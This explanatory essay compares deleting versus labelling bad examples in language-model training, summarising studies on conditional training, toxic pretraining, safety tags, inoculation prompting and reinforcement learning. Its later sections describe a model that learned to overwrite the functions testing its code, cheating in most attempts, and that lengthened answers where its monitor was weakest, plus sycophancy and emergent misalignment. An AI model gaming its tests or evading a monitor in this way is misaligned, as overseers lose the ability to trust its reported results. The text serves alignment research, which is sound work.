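The case for deleting a shop's rude replies from the training data is that the model then has less rudeness to imitate. Deletion also avoids relying on someone to supply the right label later. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that a learner can in principle produce valid outputs without ever seeing an invalid one. The case for keeping the replies and labelling them is that a model learns what rudeness is by reading it. It can then recognise a rude letter, and developers have a clearer feature inside the model to suppress. The shop also keeps the abusive letters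 that drew most of the rude replies, so the training data still covers those situations.

If leaving bad examples out is the better choice, a filtered model should behave well even when nobody steers it or when an attacker writes the prompt. If keeping them with labels is better, a model trained on the labelled examples may behave worse without steering, but it should recognise bad text more accurately, respond better to steering and lose less general ability.

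### How a label works

In conditional training, each example gives the model a letter, then a label, then the reply. The model learns p(reply | letter, label), the probability of each reply given the letter and the label. For late parcels, the best-scoring probabilities after "good" are 0.625 for the apology and 0.375 for the new date. After "bad", the rude reply has probability 1. When the shop uses the model, it inserts "good" after every letter.

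Bayes' rule shows how this relates to filtering:

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x) = b(y | x) · v(y, x) / Z(x)

This is the formula for the filtered archive, so both methods train the model to give the same replies to familiar letters. They differ only in what else the model learns and how it handles unfamiliar letters.

The label can work less well on unfamiliar letters. If every labelled letter was in English, the examples don't show whether "good" also means polite in Finnish. Suppose the model follows the label with probability s and otherwise replies rudely as often as staff did. If staff replied rudely to 20 per cent of similar letters, the model is rude with probability (1 − s) × 0.2, or 10 per cent when s is a half. If staff answered abusive letters rudely nine times in ten, the same s gives 45 per cent. The label therefore matters most where good examples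 are rarest, which is also where the model has had the least training in following it. If staff answered *every* abusive letter rudely, the training data contains no abusive letter followed by "good".

A filtered model doesn't rely on a label, so a missing label can't make it rude, though it may still be rude for other reasons. With a model trained on labelled examples, anyone who can insert the label "bad" gets a rude reply every time, whereas a model trained on the unlabelled archive gives one only a fifth of the time.

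### The first controlled comparison

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with filtering and three other methods. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line. For conditional training, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. For filtering, they dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal.

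The ordinary model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training lowered it to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first on code style and second on toxicity and personal information. Scores for both methods were still improving when training ended.

The team then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad outputs and refine them over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering generally resisted these prompts best, although a third method, which directly lowers the probability of bad text, did even better on toxicity. These results don't support the prediction that a filtered model would resist attackers better than a labelled one. Every model still got steadily worse as the prompts improved, so neither filtering nor conditional training made a model safe.

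By one measure, filtering seemed to reduce ability more than the other methods did. For personal information and code, the filtered models' outputs differed most from those of GPT-3 or a related code model. But this measure counts any departure from an ordinarily trained model as a loss, including a deliberate change of style. On a test of writing working programs, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts per problem, and it equalled or beat conditional training.

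The labels in this comparison also applied to single sentences, while the filter removed whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on sentences than on documents, so part of the labels' advantage may come from finer sorting rather than from keeping the bad text. Rathi and Radford's results with single tokens suggest that a finer filter would have done better too.

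Labels worked better when they were present from the start. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, compared with 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through. These models are tiny, but Korbak and colleagues cite good later results on toxicity from Google's PaLM 2, whose developers labelled only a fraction of the pretraining data. Labelling only a fraction may also help the model handle what users write, which is unlabelled, because a model trained with a label before every sentence has not seen text without them.

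### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept toxic text in the training data without labelling it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 per cent, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

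The researchers expected the toxic text to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for medicine, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine. With a cosine of 0.3, the same push moves it only 0.3 units away from medicine. In a toy network, the overlap for a rare kind of sequence fell sharply as the team added more examples of it. In Olmo, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity slightly better after the model was trained on 4chan data.

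The team then made the finished models less toxic by *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model's general language ability gets worse.

| Pretraining data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
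|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

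Both predictions hold in this experiment. The model trained on toxic text was more toxic without steering and easier to correct. Because the same strength of steering damages the two models by different amounts, the fairest comparison is between rows with similar losses. In that comparison, the model trained on toxic text has a large advantage on ToxiGen but almost none on RealToxicityPrompts.

The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent toxic text and then shrank. It also appeared when the team trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one trained with toxic text. Ordinary fine-tuning made little difference, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. An automated attack on the strongly steered models succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the other, a gap that chance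 could explain.

Li and colleagues added toxic text on top of the clean text, which also made the training data larger and more informal. Adding the same amount of polite forum chat instead would show how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity itself. Still, the result fits what Tice and colleagues found after post-training with their stories of misaligned AI.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

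*Safety Pretraining* combined several methods in one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text to explain the dangers. For example, a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. They turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then rewrote the dialogues as articles with a moral lesson. They also kept unsafe passages in the training data, with a warning tag inserted at about 5 per cent of the positions in them.

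The tag can work as a detector as well as a label. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations by how likely the tag is to be the next token after each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

The team measured how often harmful requests succeeded after each model received safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

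| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus tagged unsafe text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns fails to learn how to respond to them. But the next three rows add no bad examples. The rewritten passages, refusals and lessons are all good examples about bad things, and a strict filter for harmful intent would keep every one. Most of the improvement is therefore evidence for using a wider range of good examples, and only the last row is evidence for keeping bad ones with labels. That last step still cut the rate by more than half. Adding tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, left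 the rate at about 30 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of Maini's filtered models, as described earlier, and their results also gave little support to filtering alone. But none of these tests separates the effect of the labels from the effects of the rewritten text and the refusals.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Conditional training needs someone to sort the examples. Inoculation prompting avoids this by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt and removing it when the model is in use. The developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is, but not which examples contain it.

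Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by working only on the visible test. The training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes the provided test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. It had presumably learned to follow the format and write valid code without adopting the cheating.

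They also used the exercises about common divisors described earlier, which taught a model to agree with its users. Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually reduced this habit, but the effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the examples a high probability. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, the loss on a Spanish example is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and training pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If adding the prompt "You always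 speak in Spanish" raises that probability to 99 per cent, the push falls to 0.01. Capitals are still improbable with this prompt, so the model learns to use them. In the experiment, the model trained with that prompt answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, including one about unpopular tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Some prompts could bring out the misalignment after training, so the method had not removed it.

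If this explanation is right, the prompts that most strongly produce the bad behaviour before training should work best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 model described above, no prompt produced cheating before training, yet some worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to produce the bad behaviour in its experiments on emergent misalignment, perhaps because the models refuse harmful requests.

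In 2026 other researchers argued that part of the effect arises simply because models tend to tie what they learn to any fixed text in their training prompts, as described earlier. They tested seven setups based on the two earlier papers. In most setups, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also weakened some of the learned behaviour. Fixed inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted. When they replaced the single prompt with thousands of rephrasings, the wanted behaviour usually returned, but often so did much of the unwanted behaviour.

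They don't claim this explains the whole effect, and they couldn't measure its share. Wichers and colleagues had also tried unrelated instructions, which worked much worse than requests for the bad behaviour, so the meaning of the prompt does matter. To find out how much of the effect is real inoculation, a developer should also train with an irrelevant prompt of similar length for comparison, and check whether the good behaviour survives as well as whether the bad behaviour disappears.

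Inoculation can also make a model more likely to misbehave on request, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. On clean data, the added request did not significantly harm performance on the task, though in one setting the model became worse at following other instructions.

### Discarding attempts or penalising them

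In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own bad examples. Developers can exclude the attempts that a monitor flags, or keep them and apply a penalty, which serves as a kind of label.

One published benchmark compares the two approaches. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on 992 programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model define its own version of the function that tested its answers. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit such a flaw in 0.09 per cent of attempts. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, it passed by cheating in about 79 per cent of attempts, and in another 14 per cent it wrote a correct answer but replaced the tests anyway.

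With a perfect monitor, penalising cheating attempts reduced cheating to about zero, while discarding them reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Some cheating remained after discarding because an attempt that replaced the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as cheating, so it stayed in the training data and reinforced replacing the tests. Penalising the attempts that did count as cheating counteracted this by discouraging test replacement in general.

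Both methods had drawbacks when the monitor was less accurate. Penalising innocent attempts discouraged good programming, so discarding gave scores about 2.3 points higher on the programming task at the same monitor accuracy. But cheating rose above 20 per cent in four runs that discarded attempts, compared with one that penalised them. When the monitor was a language model that was right only about half the time but caught most of the cheating, penalising still gave some protection, while two of the three runs that discarded attempts ended in cheating.

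The reward values show how either method can fail. An honest but wrong program earned 0.5 for its format, and a program that passed earned 3.5. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of cheats and cuts their reward to 0.5, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is better than failing honestly. Lowering the reward for a detected cheat to −0.5 brings the average down to −0.1, though it also makes every false alarm more costly. If the developer discards the detected cheats instead, the only ones left in training are the missed tenth, and all of those earn 3.5. In one failed run the monitor was discarding more than half of all attempts, so the few cheats that slipped through had a large influence on what remained.

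Discarding flagged attempts doesn't prevent the model from learning to evade the monitor either. In one run that used this method, the model's answers grew much longer just as cheating became common, and the monitor was least accurate on long answers. The experiments also tested inoculation prompts, after which the model cheated little in some runs and almost always in others. They used one small model and usually three runs per method, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

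### What exclusion costs

Excluding text also removes any useful material in it. Mohri and Duchi measured this loss for filters that select for general quality. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the text. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and compared the best result from each version.

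The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered sets than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered sets. Large models even learned from documents whose words the researchers had put in random order, because it helps to know that "France" and "Paris" occur together. Mohri and Duchi suggest that a large enough model can handle good and bad data in separate components, while in a small one they interfere.

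They estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on data from one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest pretraining runs. The models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters and no post-training, so the estimate is a long extrapolation.

It also concerns filters that discard most of the web. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed far less and caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology. A safety filter that removes a small, well-defined body of text should do little harm to a model's abilities, while one that removes anything that looks unpleasant could do a great deal. Li and colleagues cite work by Longpre and others, who found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

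Mohri and Duchi expect one kind of bad data, false statements that look like true ones, to do harm at any scale. Enough documents saying that Copenhagen is the capital of France would teach a large model the wrong answer. In a brief check on four subjects, they found that documents supporting a correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

A developer can sometimes avoid the drawbacks of filtering by adding good text and leaving the rest of the training data alone. Tice and colleagues note that adding their documents about well-behaved AI doesn't obviously require filtering the other data.

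### Matching the choice to the property

For dangerous or private facts, the evidence favours leaving them out. A labelled fact is still in the model, and the wrong label or some fine-tuning may make the model reveal it. Korbak and colleagues' good result on personal information doesn't contradict this, because their scorer counted anything that looked like a phone number or an address and didn't test whether an attacker could extract a real one.

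The evidence favours keeping labelled examples of bad manners such as rudeness, provided the developer controls the prompt and will steer the model afterwards. A model that screens other people's messages for abuse needs such examples even more. The case for keeping them is weaker for a base model that people will use without further training, because Li's base model was more toxic before further training. It is also weaker for a model with published parameters, because anyone can supply the bad label or reverse the steering, although filtering doesn't offer much protection there either.

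False statements are a harder case because labels help only if somebody can tell which statements are false, and anyone who can do that reliably could also delete them. Leaving them out is simpler, unless the model is meant to recognise falsehoods.

For systems that act in steps, such as robots, the developer should keep the bad situation in the data but train only on the recovery from it. In reinforcement learning, penalising flagged attempts is the better default when the monitor is accurate. When the monitor often flags attempts that didn't cheat, discarding flagged attempts harms the model's learning less, but the developer has to run the training several times and check each result for cheating that the monitor missed.
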